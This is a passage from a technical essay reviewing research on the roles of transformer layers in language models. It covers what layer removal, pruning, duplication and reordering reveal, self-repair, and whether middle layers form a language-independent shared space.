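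From about the midpoint, the predictions become more certain. "Prediction neurons", which raise the probability of particular tokens, begin to appear there and are most common at about 85% of the depth. When probes were used on GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing", they were more accurate with groups of prediction neurons than with any single one, which is why the stage has "ensembling" in its name. In the last few layers, "suppression neurons", which lower the probability of particular tokens, outnumber prediction neurons. The feed-forward networks also make their largest updates in these layers, and repeating late layers makes the predictions even more certain.

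Every token passes through all four stages, so none of them is selective in the way an organ has to be. The removal results distinguish only the ends of the stack from the middle, and the evidence for a border at the midpoint comes from the other measurements. Lad and colleagues say that the borders are approximate and that several stages can occur within one layer. They call the scheme a hypothesis in the abstract of the conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), and a "framework" in the June 2025 revision.

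The million tokens were also general text. A layer that mattered only for arithmetic could disappear without changing many of the predictions.

### Which abilities pruning destroys first

Developers also remove layers for a practical reason, because a shallower model needs less memory and runs faster. This is depth pruning. ShortGPT, a method that Men and colleagues published in 2024, removes the layers that change the direction of the hidden state the least, which are those with the lowest

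```
block influence = 1 − average cosine(x_l, x_(l+1))
```

Gromov and colleagues found in the same year that models could do without many of their deep layers. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports that models in this early work kept over 80% of their accuracy on classification benchmarks after losing 20% to 25% of their layers. These benchmarks only require the model to choose between given answers.

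That figure overstates how much ability the model keeps, because it includes the accuracy that guessing alone would give. If a model falls from 65% to 52% on a test with four options per question, it keeps 80% of its accuracy. But guessing would score 25%, so the model's lead over guessing falls from 40 points to 27, about two thirds of what it was.

Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from several models with 2 to 8 billion weights, then fine-tuned them on answers that the full models had written. Llama 3.1 8B got back to about 90% of its original performance on classification, but only to 63.4% on tasks where it had to write the answer. The researchers then made recovery easier by fine-tuning all the weights on GSM8K's own training questions. The gap remained:

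| Model | Full model | After pruning | Best after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | – | 11.3% |

Part of the loss is in basic arithmetic. In one otherwise sensible solution, a pruned model multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364. To rule out problems with writing long answers, the team used 200 questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only whether the model gave the highest probability to the correct digit. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama substantially lowered accuracy on this test too. With a quarter of the layers removed, accuracy averaged 29% across three models, and fine-tuning restored only some of the lost accuracy.

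Pruned models also made more mistakes with brackets in program code, such as closing a square bracket with a round one. News summaries got hardly any worse when the team removed single layers, except where the removal garbled the text in general. So the need to generate text doesn't fully explain the damage. One wrong digit or bracket can ruin a calculation or a program, while a summary can still be good with an odd word in it.

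Even a lot of further training may not repair the damage. Minitron is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that was trained on about 94 billion tokens after half its layers were removed. Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned it further, and it reached 23.9% on GSM8K, but its score on simple arithmetic was still far below the full model's 58%. They treat this as only suggestive, because Minitron's developers removed a larger share of the layers, chose them differently, and used different training data and methods. The public version also lacks later training stages, including one on mathematics and code, after which the developers report better results.

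### Why multiple-choice scores can survive

A multiple-choice score usually depends only on which of the listed answers gets the highest probability. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and these are its probabilities for the next token (the numbers are made up):

| Next token | Full model | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Sydney | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Melbourne | 0.05 | 0.02 |
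| the | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The pruned model still ranks Canberra above the other cities, so it passes the multiple-choice version. If it has to write the answer, it starts with "the" and may never name Canberra. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found this pattern in real models. On questions that the full model could answer in both formats, the pruned models often failed to produce an answer that they could still pick from a list.

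Longer answers add a second problem, because errors accumulate. Lad and colleagues found that removing a layer leaves up to 95% of next-token choices unchanged. Even at 95%, a 100-token answer would stay exactly the same only about 0.6% of the time if the changes were independent. Many changes are harmless, but in a reasoning model, later steps depend on every number already written.

In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on the same benchmark, MMLU, in three ways. When they compared the probabilities of given answers or continuations, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the models had to write their answers, removing middle and deep layers also lowered scores substantially. The scoring method alone can therefore make a layer look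 important or redundant.

A written answer can also fail for reasons that have little to do with reasoning. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) studied reasoning models with a large share of their weights set to zero. These models often kept writing without finishing, sometimes after reaching the correct answer. The answers they did finish were still mostly right. When one model with half its weights set to zero was allowed to write four times as much on hard competition problems, its share of unfinished answers fell from 42.5% to 12.5%. But its accuracy hardly changed, so most of the newly finished answers were probably wrong, which suggests the model had lost more than the ability to stop.

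### Layers for recall and layers for mathematics

Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend mostly on early layers and reasoning on deeper ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points on a task that required matching a key to its stored value. Removing any later layer made almost no difference. In Qwen3-8B, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 alone sharply lowered accuracy on GSM8K, by more than 50 points in the worst cases.

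However, the researchers scored the retrieval task by comparing probabilities and GSM8K by having the model write out a solution. Their MMLU results show that this difference alone can make deeper layers look more important. MathQA, a set of maths problems also scored by probability, is a fairer comparison with the retrieval task. Removing early layers lowered MathQA accuracy by at most 6 points, removing layers towards the middle of the stack lowered it less, and there was no sign of a crucial deep layer.

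The drop at layer 35 may instead occur because it is the last layer of Qwen3-8B, where damage could garble the output whatever the task. Song and colleagues traced much of the effect to a few attention heads, which they call reasoning heads. To rule out this explanation, they would have to show that the model can still do a different writing task without those heads. The results for Llama 3.1 8B also fit their conclusion less well, since its accuracy on GSM8K depended most on early and middle layers.

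*Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) likewise places knowledge in lower layers and reasoning in higher ones. It compares a model's hidden states when it answers immediately with those when it reasons first. Their similarity, measured by CKA, stays high in the lower layers and then declines. This evidence is only correlational, and late layers would differ anyway if the model were about to write different words.

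The best evidence for a specialised layer comes from Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*. They zeroed the layers of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B one at a time and tested the models on GSM8K, MATH500 (a set of competition problems) and TriviaQA. Removing layer 23 from Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 from Llama, lowered maths accuracy by 60% to 80%. On TriviaQA, the largest drop from removing any single layer was between 10% and 30%. Qwen still wrote fluently without layer 23.

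The same layers were critical in four versions of each model: the base model straight from pre-training, one fine-tuned to follow instructions, one trained on a stronger model's answers, and one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. This supports Ng's view that pre-training creates such structures, although a base model doesn't show when during pre-training they formed.

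Removing a layer could still produce much of this contrast by weakening the model generally. Suppose it lowers the chance of getting any single step right from 99% to 80%. Accuracy on a one-step factual question then drops by 19 points, while accuracy on a ten-step maths problem drops from about 90% to 11%. These figures are made up but close to the real ones. The single-digit test by Shrestha and colleagues counts against this explanation, because Llama still got worse when it lost a layer near the middle, even though the test involved no long solution in which errors could accumulate. Another check is to see whether the small drops on TriviaQA are largest at the same layers as the drops in maths. If they are, these layers probably do something that both tasks need.

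Qwen's layer 23 seems to have a role beyond mathematics. Shrestha and colleagues found that removing it from the same model also sharply increased mismatched brackets in code. Perhaps the layer helps the model keep exact track of symbols, which both calculations and programs require. If so, it would resemble the transistors that seemed specific to Donkey Kong but performed a simpler operation.

The critical layers may also be those where the hidden state changes the most. Nepal and colleagues clustered the tokens of a long maths prompt by hidden state, and compared the clusters at each layer with those at the first. The clusters changed sharply around layers 20 to 25 in Qwen and 13 to 18 in Llama, ranges that include all the critical layers. They hardly changed with a prompt of trivia questions. Removing a layer that makes a large change gives the next layer especially unfamiliar input, so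 this mismatch could cause some of the damage. But a layer that changes the hidden state much more for mathematics than for trivia shows a kind of selectivity. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because it used one prompt per task and the maths prompt contained more varied tokens.

None of these studies shows a double dissociation between layers. Taken together, they have found three of the four possible results:

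| Layer removed | Recall or retrieval | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| one of the first layers | fails | fails |
| a critical later layer | drops a little | drops a lot |
| most other layers | drops a little | drops a little |
| not found | drops a lot | drops a little |

An earlier version of *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* claimed that factual recall has no critical layers. The conference abstract is suitably cautious, reporting that recall shows relatively smaller drops. Recall and reasoning may also be hard to separate cleanly because most tasks require both, so *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats them as tendencies along a continuum.

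Shrestha and colleagues came closest to finding effects in opposite directions. Removing layer 24 from Mistral made it keep generating text after a valid answer without hurting its scores, while removing the critical layers from Qwen and Llama hurt their scores but left the text mostly fluent. However, these effects were in different models, and stopping after an answer isn't a type of data.

The critical layers also don't form the wide trough that an organ should produce. In Llama, layers 15 and 18 matter far more for mathematics than the two layers between them. If layers 15 to 18 worked only as a whole, removing layer 16 or 17 should be just as harmful. Qwen is a slightly better candidate because the layers around layer 23 also matter, though less than layer 23 itself.

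### Self-repair

Removing layer 16 or 17 might do little harm because later layers change their output when an earlier one is missing and partly correct the error, which researchers call self-repair. Lad and colleagues consider self-repair and redundancy, where several layers do overlapping work all the time, possible reasons why the middle layers are so robust.

As a made-up example, suppose that two layers, A and B, both raise the score of the correct next token. B normally adds little, because A has already done most of the work, but it adds more when A's contribution is missing:

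| Layers removed | A adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| A | – | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | – | 4 |
| A and B | – | – | 0 |

Together, the two layers provide all the support for the correct answer, but removing either one alone causes a drop of only 1 point. A plot of single removals would therefore make both look unimportant.

Some compensation can happen without a backup layer. If a later layer normally cancels three quarters of what A writes, removing A also removes the cancellation, so the final hidden state loses only the remaining quarter. The rescaling before each layer can also help. Suppose the residual stream consists of a useful part of length 4 and A's contribution of length 3, at right angles to it. The total length is 5, so after rescaling to length 1, the useful part has length 0.8. Without A, the useful part has length 1, so later layers receive a stronger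 version of it.

A harmless removal is therefore weak evidence that a layer does nothing. A sharp drop in performance is stronger evidence that the layer matters, because it occurs despite any repair by the remaining layers, although the cause could still be a poor fit between the newly connected layers. For Ng's question, this means a flat stretch in a removal plot can't rule out an organ whose work other layers can take over. But such an organ would not meet the condition that its layers work only as a whole.

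Removing several layers together can reveal contributions that don't show up when layers are removed one at a time. Removing some of Llama 3.1 8B's deeper layers individually has minimal effect, but the model's GSM8K score fell from 79.3% to 0.9% when Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of its layers. The model could have run out of layers that compensate for missing ones, or the damage from each removal could have accumulated. Comparing the loss from removing two layers together with the sum of the losses from removing each alone would distinguish these explanations. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, fewer than the 528 blocks in a duplication map of the same model.

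## How removal and duplication results fit together

Ng told patchnull that his picture was quite different from what ablation experiments usually show. Both could be right, because removing a block tests whether the rest of the model needs what the block adds, while duplicating it tests whether running it again helps and whether the later layers still work on the altered hidden state.

Most ablation studies have also removed one layer at a time, while Ng's main results came from repeating several layers together. For example, *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports that 21 of the 31 layers tested in LLaMA-2-7B could each be removed alone without raising perplexity by 0.5 or more.

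### The four combinations

For any block and any task, the two tests have four possible outcomes:

| | Duplication helps | Duplication harms |
|---|---|---|
| **Removal harms** | the model needs the block and benefits from more of it | the model needs the block exactly once |
| **Removal is harmless** | other layers can replace the block, but a second pass still adds something | the block adds little of use, and a second pass disturbs later layers |

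A stage that reads in tokens belongs in the top right. An organ belongs in the top left for its own task and should have little effect on other tasks. Layers that gradually refine the answer also belong in the top left, so that outcome can't distinguish them from an organ. To tell them apart, we have to test parts of the block as well:

| Intervention | Organ | Stage | Refinement layers |
|---|---|---|---|
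| remove the whole block | its own task fails | every task fails | most tasks get somewhat worse |
| remove one layer of it | its own task fails | depends on the layer | a small part of that damage |
| duplicate the whole block | its own task improves | most tasks get worse | most tasks improve a little |
| duplicate one layer of it | no gain | depends on the layer | a small part of that gain |

The predicted gain from duplicating an organ is less certain than the predicted damage from removing it. A block that computes an exact cube root finishes the calculation in one pass, so duplicating it might not help even if it meets every condition for an organ. Such a block would not show up on Ng's maps, but the damage from removing it would reveal it.

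### A simple scaling model

A simple model, which doesn't come from any published study, connects the two results. Suppose a block receives the hidden state x and adds S. Multiply that addition by a number s, so that the next layer receives x + sS. Then s = 0 is removal, s = 1 is the normal model, and s = 2 is duplication if the second pass adds the same update as the first. Near s = 1, the loss (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better) is roughly

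```
loss(s) ≈ loss(1) + a(s − 1) + (b/2)(s − 1)²

change from removal (s = 0):        b/2 − a
change from duplication (s = 2):    b/2 + a
```

The slope a is negative if a slightly stronger update would help. The curvature b is positive if the loss curves upwards around the normal strength, so that large changes in either direction eventually do harm. Some examples:

| Slope a | Curvature b | Removal changes the loss by | Duplication changes the loss by |
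|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.4 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| −0.1 | 0.4 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

In the first row, removing the block makes the model worse by 0.5 and duplicating it makes the model better by 0.1. If b is positive, a block that helps when duplicated must hurt when removed, because duplication helps only if a is below −b/2, and removal then makes the model worse by more than b. A block that hurts when removed doesn't always help when duplicated, as the second row shows. If removal is harmless and duplication helps, b must be negative, as in the last row.

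So unless b is negative, removing layers 45 to 51 from Ng's 72-billion-weight model should clearly damage the tasks that improved when he duplicated those layers. Nobody seems to have published a test of this.

The model also gives reason to doubt the argument in *Training-Free Looped Transformers* that the redundancy which makes a middle layer safe to delete also makes it safe to repeat. If removal changes nothing and b is positive, a must equal b/2, and duplication then worsens performance by b. Repetition would be safe only if a and b were both close to zero, and then it would help little. The same problem affects patchnull's suggestion to choose layers to duplicate by similarity, if that means choosing the layers with the smallest updates.

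Training should push the slope towards zero on text like the training data. Doubling the weights of a feed-forward network's final matrix doubles its update, so training could easily have strengthened the update if that lowered the loss. On typical text, removal and duplication should then each raise the loss by about b/2. A particular task can still have a negative slope if other kinds of text have a positive one. Duplication could therefore help arithmetic and harm something else even if the model has no organ for arithmetic, because training sets one strength for all text. This argument is weaker for whole blocks, and later fine-tuning could shift the balance between positive and negative slopes.

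### Where the scaling model breaks down

The most serious problem with the scaling model is that the second pass can make a different update from the first. In the earlier example with two equations, the solution is (2, 4) and a normal pass gives (4, 3). Doubling the update gives (8, 6), which is much farther from the solution, so the model would wrongly predict that duplication does harm. Running both layers again gives (2.5, 3.75), which is much closer.

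A useful control would be to multiply a block's update by two without running the block again, and compare the result with real duplication. If both bring the same gain, the extra pass adds nothing beyond a larger update in the same direction. If only real duplication helps, the gain comes from the block processing its own output, which is closer to Ng's idea of a second pass at the problem.

A second weakness is that 0 and 2 are both far from 1. *BitFlipScope* (2025), a paper on locating memory errors in language models, varied the strength of one block's contribution from 0.2 to 1.8. The change in loss levelled off below 0.6 and above 1.4, whereas a quadratic curve would keep getting steeper. Sometimes the damage is far greater than a gentle curve would suggest. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* reports that running a three-layer block twice in a toy network raised the average squared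 error from 0.015 to 2.88, while two half steps raised it only to 0.36.

The effects of neighbouring layers also don't simply add up. *Accordion* (2026) studies a model that runs some of its layers twice. When the second-pass updates of layers 7, 8 and 9 were removed one at a time, the three separate increases in loss summed to 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token (a nat is a standard unit of loss). Removing all three together raised the loss by 8.07 thousandths.

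The average for a single layer is therefore 8.22, slightly more than the figure for removing all three. If backup layers were compensating for the missing ones, removing all three together would do more harm than the sum of the single removals. The result looks more like the recipe Ng describes, in which a second pass with one step missing is no better than no second pass. But a partly repeated block may also leave the hidden state in an unfamiliar form, and the paper doesn't claim to have identified the cause.

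### Rearranging the middle layers

Before Ng's post, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, had compared removal with several ways of rearranging layers. They imagine the layers as painters on an assembly line, each adding a few strokes to a canvas or passing it on unchanged. Their main models were Llama 2 7B, with 32 layers, and BERT-Large, with 24. They changed a range of layers centred on the middle of the stack and gradually widened it. In a nine-layer model, the versions would look like this:

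```
normal:            0 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 6 → 7 → 8
skipped:           0 → 1 → 7 → 8
reversed:          0 → 1 → 6 → 5 → 4 → 3 → 2 → 7 → 8
parallel:          0 → 1 → average of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 → 7 → 8
centre copies:     0 → 1 → 4 → 4 → 4 → 4 → 4 → 7 → 8
```

They also ran the middle layers in random order, averaging the results over ten orders. In another test, they repeated the parallel version by feeding its averaged output back into the same layers. For Llama, they scored each version on five benchmarks, on a scale where guessing scored 0 and the full model scored 1, and took the median.

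Performance declined gradually in all versions except the one with copies of the centre layer, which soon fell to the level of guessing. Reversing the layers did less damage than skipping them, and running them in a random order did less still. Layers therefore still contribute something useful when their input comes from a different layer than usual. Running the layers in parallel did less damage than skipping them but more than reversing them, and running them in parallel three times did the least of all. The effect of skipping was similar in Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion weights, while the performance of Pythia 6.9B fell more, particularly when the order changed.

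The failure of the centre copies might seem to contradict Ng, but it is a different operation. It deletes all the other layers in the range and runs one layer many times, whereas Ng keeps every layer and runs each one twice. Suppose each of the five layers adds an update of length 1, all at right angles to one another, and always adds the same update whatever it receives. The distance from the normal hidden state is then:

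| Version | Updates added | Distance from normal |
|---|---|---|
| reversed | one from each layer | 0 |
| parallel | a fifth of one from each layer | 1.8 |
| skipped | none | 2.2 |
| whole block duplicated | two from each layer | 2.2 |
| centre copies | five from the centre layer | 4.5 |

The order matches Sun and colleagues' results for the four versions in this table that they tested. They also found that the hidden states in the version with centre copies drift away from one another. The gap between centre copies and skipping grows as the range includes more layers.

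The table also suggests a simpler explanation for why repeating the parallel version helps. Averaging M layers shrinks their combined update to 1/M of its normal size, and M passes restore it. Consistent with this, Sun and colleagues found that the best number of passes was roughly proportional to the number of parallel layers. The improvement may come mostly from restoring the update's size, so it isn't good evidence that a normal block benefits from a second pass. This can't be the whole explanation, because three parallel passes did better than running the layers in a random order, which keeps all the updates at full size.

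They also tried something closer to Ng's method, repeating layers of Llama 2 7B two or three times, but the score was always below that of the unmodified model. If they again used only ranges centred on the middle of the model, they tested about 16 of the 528 blocks in its duplication map, so they could easily have missed a useful one.

The most interesting result for the question of organs is that most of the changes hurt accuracy most on ARC's science questions and GSM8K's maths problems. In one answer, the version that ran layers in parallel set up the right calculations but computed 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 instead of 49.50. Reversing the layers keeps all of them, so the drop in maths after reversing suggests that calculations depend more on layer order than the commonsense tasks do. Even so, accuracy fell only gradually, whereas the model should have failed completely if its layers were steps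 that had to run in a strict order.

Later work confirms that similar-looking tests of redundancy can disagree. *No Free Swap* (2026) compares replacing one layer with another and swapping the two. Both tests identify the same redundant layers in models like Llama 3.1 8B, but in models like Qwen3-8B, replacement does not reliably show which layers can be removed. A model that tolerates repeated layers can also still be sensitive to their order. Kapl and colleagues swapped pairs of layers in a model trained to run the same four layers six times, and it lost much more accuracy than an ordinary model did.

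### Skipping and repeating layers question by question

If models contained organs for different tasks, the best layers to skip or repeat might depend on the question. In *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2025) searched for the best sequence of layers for each question. Starting from the normal sequence, the search could skip or repeat up to four neighbouring layers at a time. It used 200 attempts per question, with 500 questions per benchmark, and favoured changes that had led to correct answers.

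A follow-up, *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), ran a similar search on four models. The percentages below count a question as correct if the search found a sequence that answered it. ARC-Easy has multiple-choice science questions, and DART-Math has five levels of difficulty.

| Study and model | Test | Original | Skips only | Repeats only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, LLaMA-3-3B base | ARC-Easy | 27.8 | 75.4 | 65.4 | 95.8 |
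| 2025, LLaMA-3-8B instruct | ARC-Easy | 76.0 | 92.8 | 89.2 | 95.8 |
| 2025, LLaMA-3-8B instruct | DART-Math, easiest | 10.0 | 44.2 | 30.0 | 84.2 |
| 2025, LLaMA-3-8B instruct | DART-Math, hardest | 12.4 | 13.4 | 21.6 | 47.8 |
| 2026, Qwen3-8B | DART-Math, easiest | 42.3 | 67.1 | 70.3 | 92.4 |
| 2026, Qwen3-8B | DART-Math, hardest | 8.6 | 18.7 | 22.5 | 44.2 |

These gains are weak evidence of what a rearranged model can do, because the search checks each attempt against the correct answer. If every altered model picked one of four options at random, at least one of ten would be right 94% of the time. All six models in the 2025 study scored exactly 95.8% on ARC-Easy, including one that started near chance. Perhaps the search found the right letter for every question the program could mark properly. The original 8B model also did slightly worse on the easiest maths problems than on the hardest,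 so many of its answers probably failed for reasons other than difficulty.

Comparing skips with repeats has the same flaw, because whichever change produces a wider variety of answers has more chances to include the right one. In 2025, skips beat repeats on both multiple-choice tests in all six models. In 2026, repeats beat skips in every combination of model and difficulty, and Westerhoff and colleagues also found that repeats did better in their own search on six models. But they found that the sequences from MMLU-Pro were fitted to the position of the correct answer in the list, not to the content of the question. A sequence that makes the model favour option C would seem to correct many errors without improving its reasoning.

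The search results are more useful for locating layers the model can't do without. In the 2025 study, successful sequences almost never skipped the earliest layers, and skips became more common in the middle. In the small base models, repeats clustered towards the end. This is surprising because most other duplication studies found the best blocks in the first half or near the middle. Repeating late layers may simply be an efficient way to change the final answer.

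The 2026 paper also reports that 57.7% of the segments in successful sequences were single layers, which counts against the idea that only whole blocks help. But Westerhoff and colleagues found such short segments only when they ran the original search on the original selection of questions, and they suspect a bias in the search. After its first step, the released program could change only one layer at a time.

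A working system has to choose a sequence of layers without seeing the answer. Li and colleagues trained a small network to do this, and it raised the accuracy of LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct on the easiest maths problems from 51.1% to 54.6%. The system's gains came only from repaired answer formats.

### Both interventions on one map

The closest thing to a direct comparison also comes from Westerhoff and colleagues. Besides repeating every block of Qwen3-8B, they skipped every block and tested the model on the same questions:

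| Layers | Skipping | Repeating |
|---|---|---|
| blocks that cross layer 6 | accuracy collapses | accuracy collapses |
| middle layers | mostly harmful | a gain for the best block, layers 18 to 22 |
| after layer 25 | roughly neutral | no clear result reported |

Blocks that cross layer 6 behave as expected at the edge of a stage. If skipping the best middle block does as much harm as skipping its neighbours, its results fit both the organ and refinement explanations. The map can't be used to distinguish these explanations because it combines questions from six subjects in one score. No study appears to have mapped both removal and duplication on the same model with separate scores for different tasks.

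Such an experiment would be feasible. Qwen3-8B has 666 blocks, and testing each one three ways (removed, duplicated, and with its update doubled but no second pass) would take about 2,000 variants. Each variant should answer several hundred new questions in arithmetic, factual recall and judging emotions. Measuring the loss on the correct answer would give all three tasks the same unit. The scaling model would then give a slope and a curvature for each block on each task.

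The researchers should also measure accuracy on written answers, but they would have to check for answers that run out of space. Sukthanker and Cameron fine-tuned a model with 0.8 billion weights to run a block twice, and it scored 48.2% on maths problems, compared with 43.9% for an identically trained model without the loop. Part of the advantage came from finishing more answers. When a simple rule ended the reasoning in time for both models to write an answer, they scored 56.5% and 54.2%, so about half of the gain disappeared. Models with 4 and 9 billion weights did not gain significantly from the loop, even without that rule.

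A much smaller test would be enough for Ng's best candidate, the arithmetic patch in GLM-4.7. It takes nine altered models, one without layers 35 to 42 and eight that each lack one of those layers. If the patch is an organ, removing any one layer should damage arithmetic nearly as much as removing all eight. If removing one layer does only a little harm, and the eight separate losses add up to roughly the damage from removing all eight, the layers are probably refining the answer step by step.

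## Whether different data types use different layers

Even if arithmetic in GLM-4.7 needed all of layers 35 to 42, those layers would be an organ in Ng's sense only if other types of data did not need them. Different forms of input, such as Chinese and program code, seem to largely share the middle layers. Models contain parts that specialise in certain tasks, but the best evidence for this comes from individual neurons rather than blocks of layers.

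### Comparing sentences across languages

Evan Maunder compared a model's hidden states for different languages, and Ng extended the comparison in the third part of his series. Ng tested five models on a hand-made set of 64 sentences, and he also included code and LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. He concluded that the middle layers represent content in a form that no longer depends on the input's language.

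Comparing 64 sentences with each other gives 64 × 63 / 2 = 2,016 pairs. Each sentence appears in 63 pairs, so one oddly worded sentence could affect many of them, and the evidence is closer to 64 independent observations than to 2,016.

The raw average cosines were 0.902, 0.891 and 0.829. All are high, probably because hidden states at the same layer share a component. Suppose this component alone accounts for the lowest value, 0.829, and all hidden states have the same length. Centering removes it, which changes 0.902 to (0.902 − 0.829) / (1 − 0.829), or about 0.43, and 0.891 to about 0.36. The difference between these two averages grows from 0.01 to 0.06, so centering makes such comparisons much easier to interpret.

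Sentence length can also inflate a raw cosine. Researchers often represent a sentence by the average of its tokens' hidden states. Mitra and Kumar (2026) show in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* that averaging over more tokens cancels more of what is specific to each token and leaves the shared component. For two unrelated texts with m and n tokens, the expected cosine is roughly

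```
cosine = 1 / √((1 + ρ/m)(1 + ρ/n))
```

where ρ is the squared length of a typical token's own part divided by the squared length of the shared part. If the two parts are equally long, ρ is 1, and unrelated texts get these scores:

| Tokens in each text | Cosine |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.95 |

Unrelated sentences of five to ten tokens could therefore score about as high as Ng's raw averages. The formula assumes that the tokens in a text are independent, which they aren't, but real models show a similar effect. In Mistral-7B, the ratio of sentence lengths explained 23% of the variation in cosine similarity between English sentences and their French translations, and 33% for German translations. It explained less than 1% when similarity was measured with CKA.

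The effect of centering depends on which average one subtracts. As a made-up example, let each hidden state be the sum of a shared vector of length 10, a vector of length 3 for the language and a vector of length 2 for the meaning, all at right angles. With many languages, the cosines would be:

| Pair of sentences | Raw | Minus the overall average | Minus each language's average |
|---|---|---|---|
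| same meaning, different language | 0.92 | 0.31 | 1 |
| same language, different meaning | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0 |
| both different | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |

Language matters more than meaning after the overall average is subtracted, but it seems not to matter at all after each language's own average is subtracted. The last column would show that the model arranges meanings in the same way for every language, though the hidden state could still contain information about the language.

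Mitra and Kumar believe that the languages really do converge, and their CKA score for Mistral-7B on English and French is 0.9997. This score is weaker evidence than it looks. They compared only tokens spelled the same in both languages, presumably often names, numbers and punctuation, and some sentence pairs may have had just three of them. Even two sets of three random vectors have a CKA close to 1 in a space with thousands of dimensions, because the vectors in each set are all about equally far apart.

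### A shared space for languages, code, images and sound

*Do Llamas Work in English?*, an older paper from 2024 on the Llama 2 models, follows the hidden state of the last token in a non-English prompt that has exactly one correct next token. In the early layers, the hidden state is far from any output. In the middle layers, it already points to the right answer, but gives a higher probability to the English word than to the word in the prompt's language. The word in the prompt's language becomes more probable only near the last layer. Mitra and Kumar list this paper among those that rely on averaged cosines, but their criticism doesn't apply because the method follows a single token and doesn't average over tokens.

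Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested a broader version of the idea in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They propose that a model converts different data types into one shared space, where inputs with similar meanings are close together, and converts the result back at the end. The name comes from a neuroscience theory about a brain hub that combines information from different senses.

The language test compared the last token's hidden states for 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations. The cosine between translations exceeded 0.8 in some middle layers. The test also subtracted the average cosine for sentences that didn't match, which removes most of the effect of a component shared across sentences. Translations were clearly more alike than unrelated sentences only in the middle layers.

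When Llama 3 was given Chinese text, the logit lens favoured the English translation of the next word over the Chinese word from about layer 17 to layer 31. For Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, it favoured Chinese even when the text was English. BLOOM was trained on a more balanced mixture and showed no clear preference, but its middle layers still represented translations similarly, so the shared space doesn't have to be English.

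The researchers found similar patterns for other inputs. At 6,923 commas in Python lists, the middle layers of Llama 2 gave a higher probability to the word "and" than to the item that came next. They report similar trends for arithmetic expressions. In models that also accept images or audio, the hidden states for an image or a sound were closer to those for a matching description than to those for an unrelated one, although the similarity was lower for images than for translations.

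Similar hidden states might have no effect on the output, so Wu and colleagues also changed them and observed what the models did:

| Input | Change to the hidden states | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Python code | added the difference between "start" and "end", to turn `range(end)` into `range(0, end)` | the intended code in up to 67% of 159 cases |
| Picture with two colours | replaced one colour's hidden states with vectors for the name of a third colour | the expected pair of colours in over 80% of cases, with the best choice of layer |
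| Animal sound | added the difference between another animal's name and the correct one | the answer to whether the animal is a mammal moved in the intended direction |

These results are good evidence that the later layers can use the same kind of vector whatever the input was. The colour test is especially convincing because the model still had to name the unchanged colour correctly, so the new vectors can't simply have made it repeat one word.

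The evidence from steering across languages is much weaker. Wu and colleagues report consistent success in making Llama 3 continue Spanish and Chinese texts more positively or negatively by adding vectors for "Good" or "Bad". But for Chinese, the English "Good" vector raised the average sentiment only from 0.178 to 0.179, and the vector from the Chinese word for "good" lowered it to 0.153. The standard deviation across repeated runs was about 0.03, so most of the changes are too small to interpret.

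### Language-specific work near the ends

If the middle layers are shared, the parts that handle particular languages should be concentrated near the ends of the model. In *LinguaMap*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers that control which language a model answers in. They first showed that a model can solve a problem but answer in the wrong language. On MMLU questions in six languages, Qwen-3-32B got 52% right when the instructions were in the same language as the question, and 45% of its answers were in that language. When the instructions were in English, accuracy rose to 60.5%, but only 8% of the answers were in the question's language.

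In both Qwen and BLOOM, the hidden states for English and five other languages became much more similar in the early layers, stayed similar through the middle layers and diverged again at the end. Tamo and colleagues averaged the hidden states over tokens and used raw cosines, so sentence length could affect the values. But length can't easily explain the rise and fall in similarity, because a sentence has the same number of tokens at every layer. A large shared component present only in the middle layers could explain that pattern.

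They then fine-tuned only the final layers, which contain 3% to 5% of the weights, or about two or three of Qwen's 64 layers. Both models then answered in the right language over 98% of the time, almost exactly as often as after fine-tuning the whole model. Fine-tuning the last layers is therefore enough to correct the output language. This doesn't prove that those layers normally determine the language, because training can change what layers do. The claim that fine-tuning preserved accuracy means little for BLOOM, which had scored 16% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing.

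Qwen's higher accuracy with English instructions suggests that the shared space is incomplete. If the middle layers represented meaning in the same way for every language, the language of the instructions shouldn't affect accuracy. But the early layers might instead be worse at converting some languages into that shared space.

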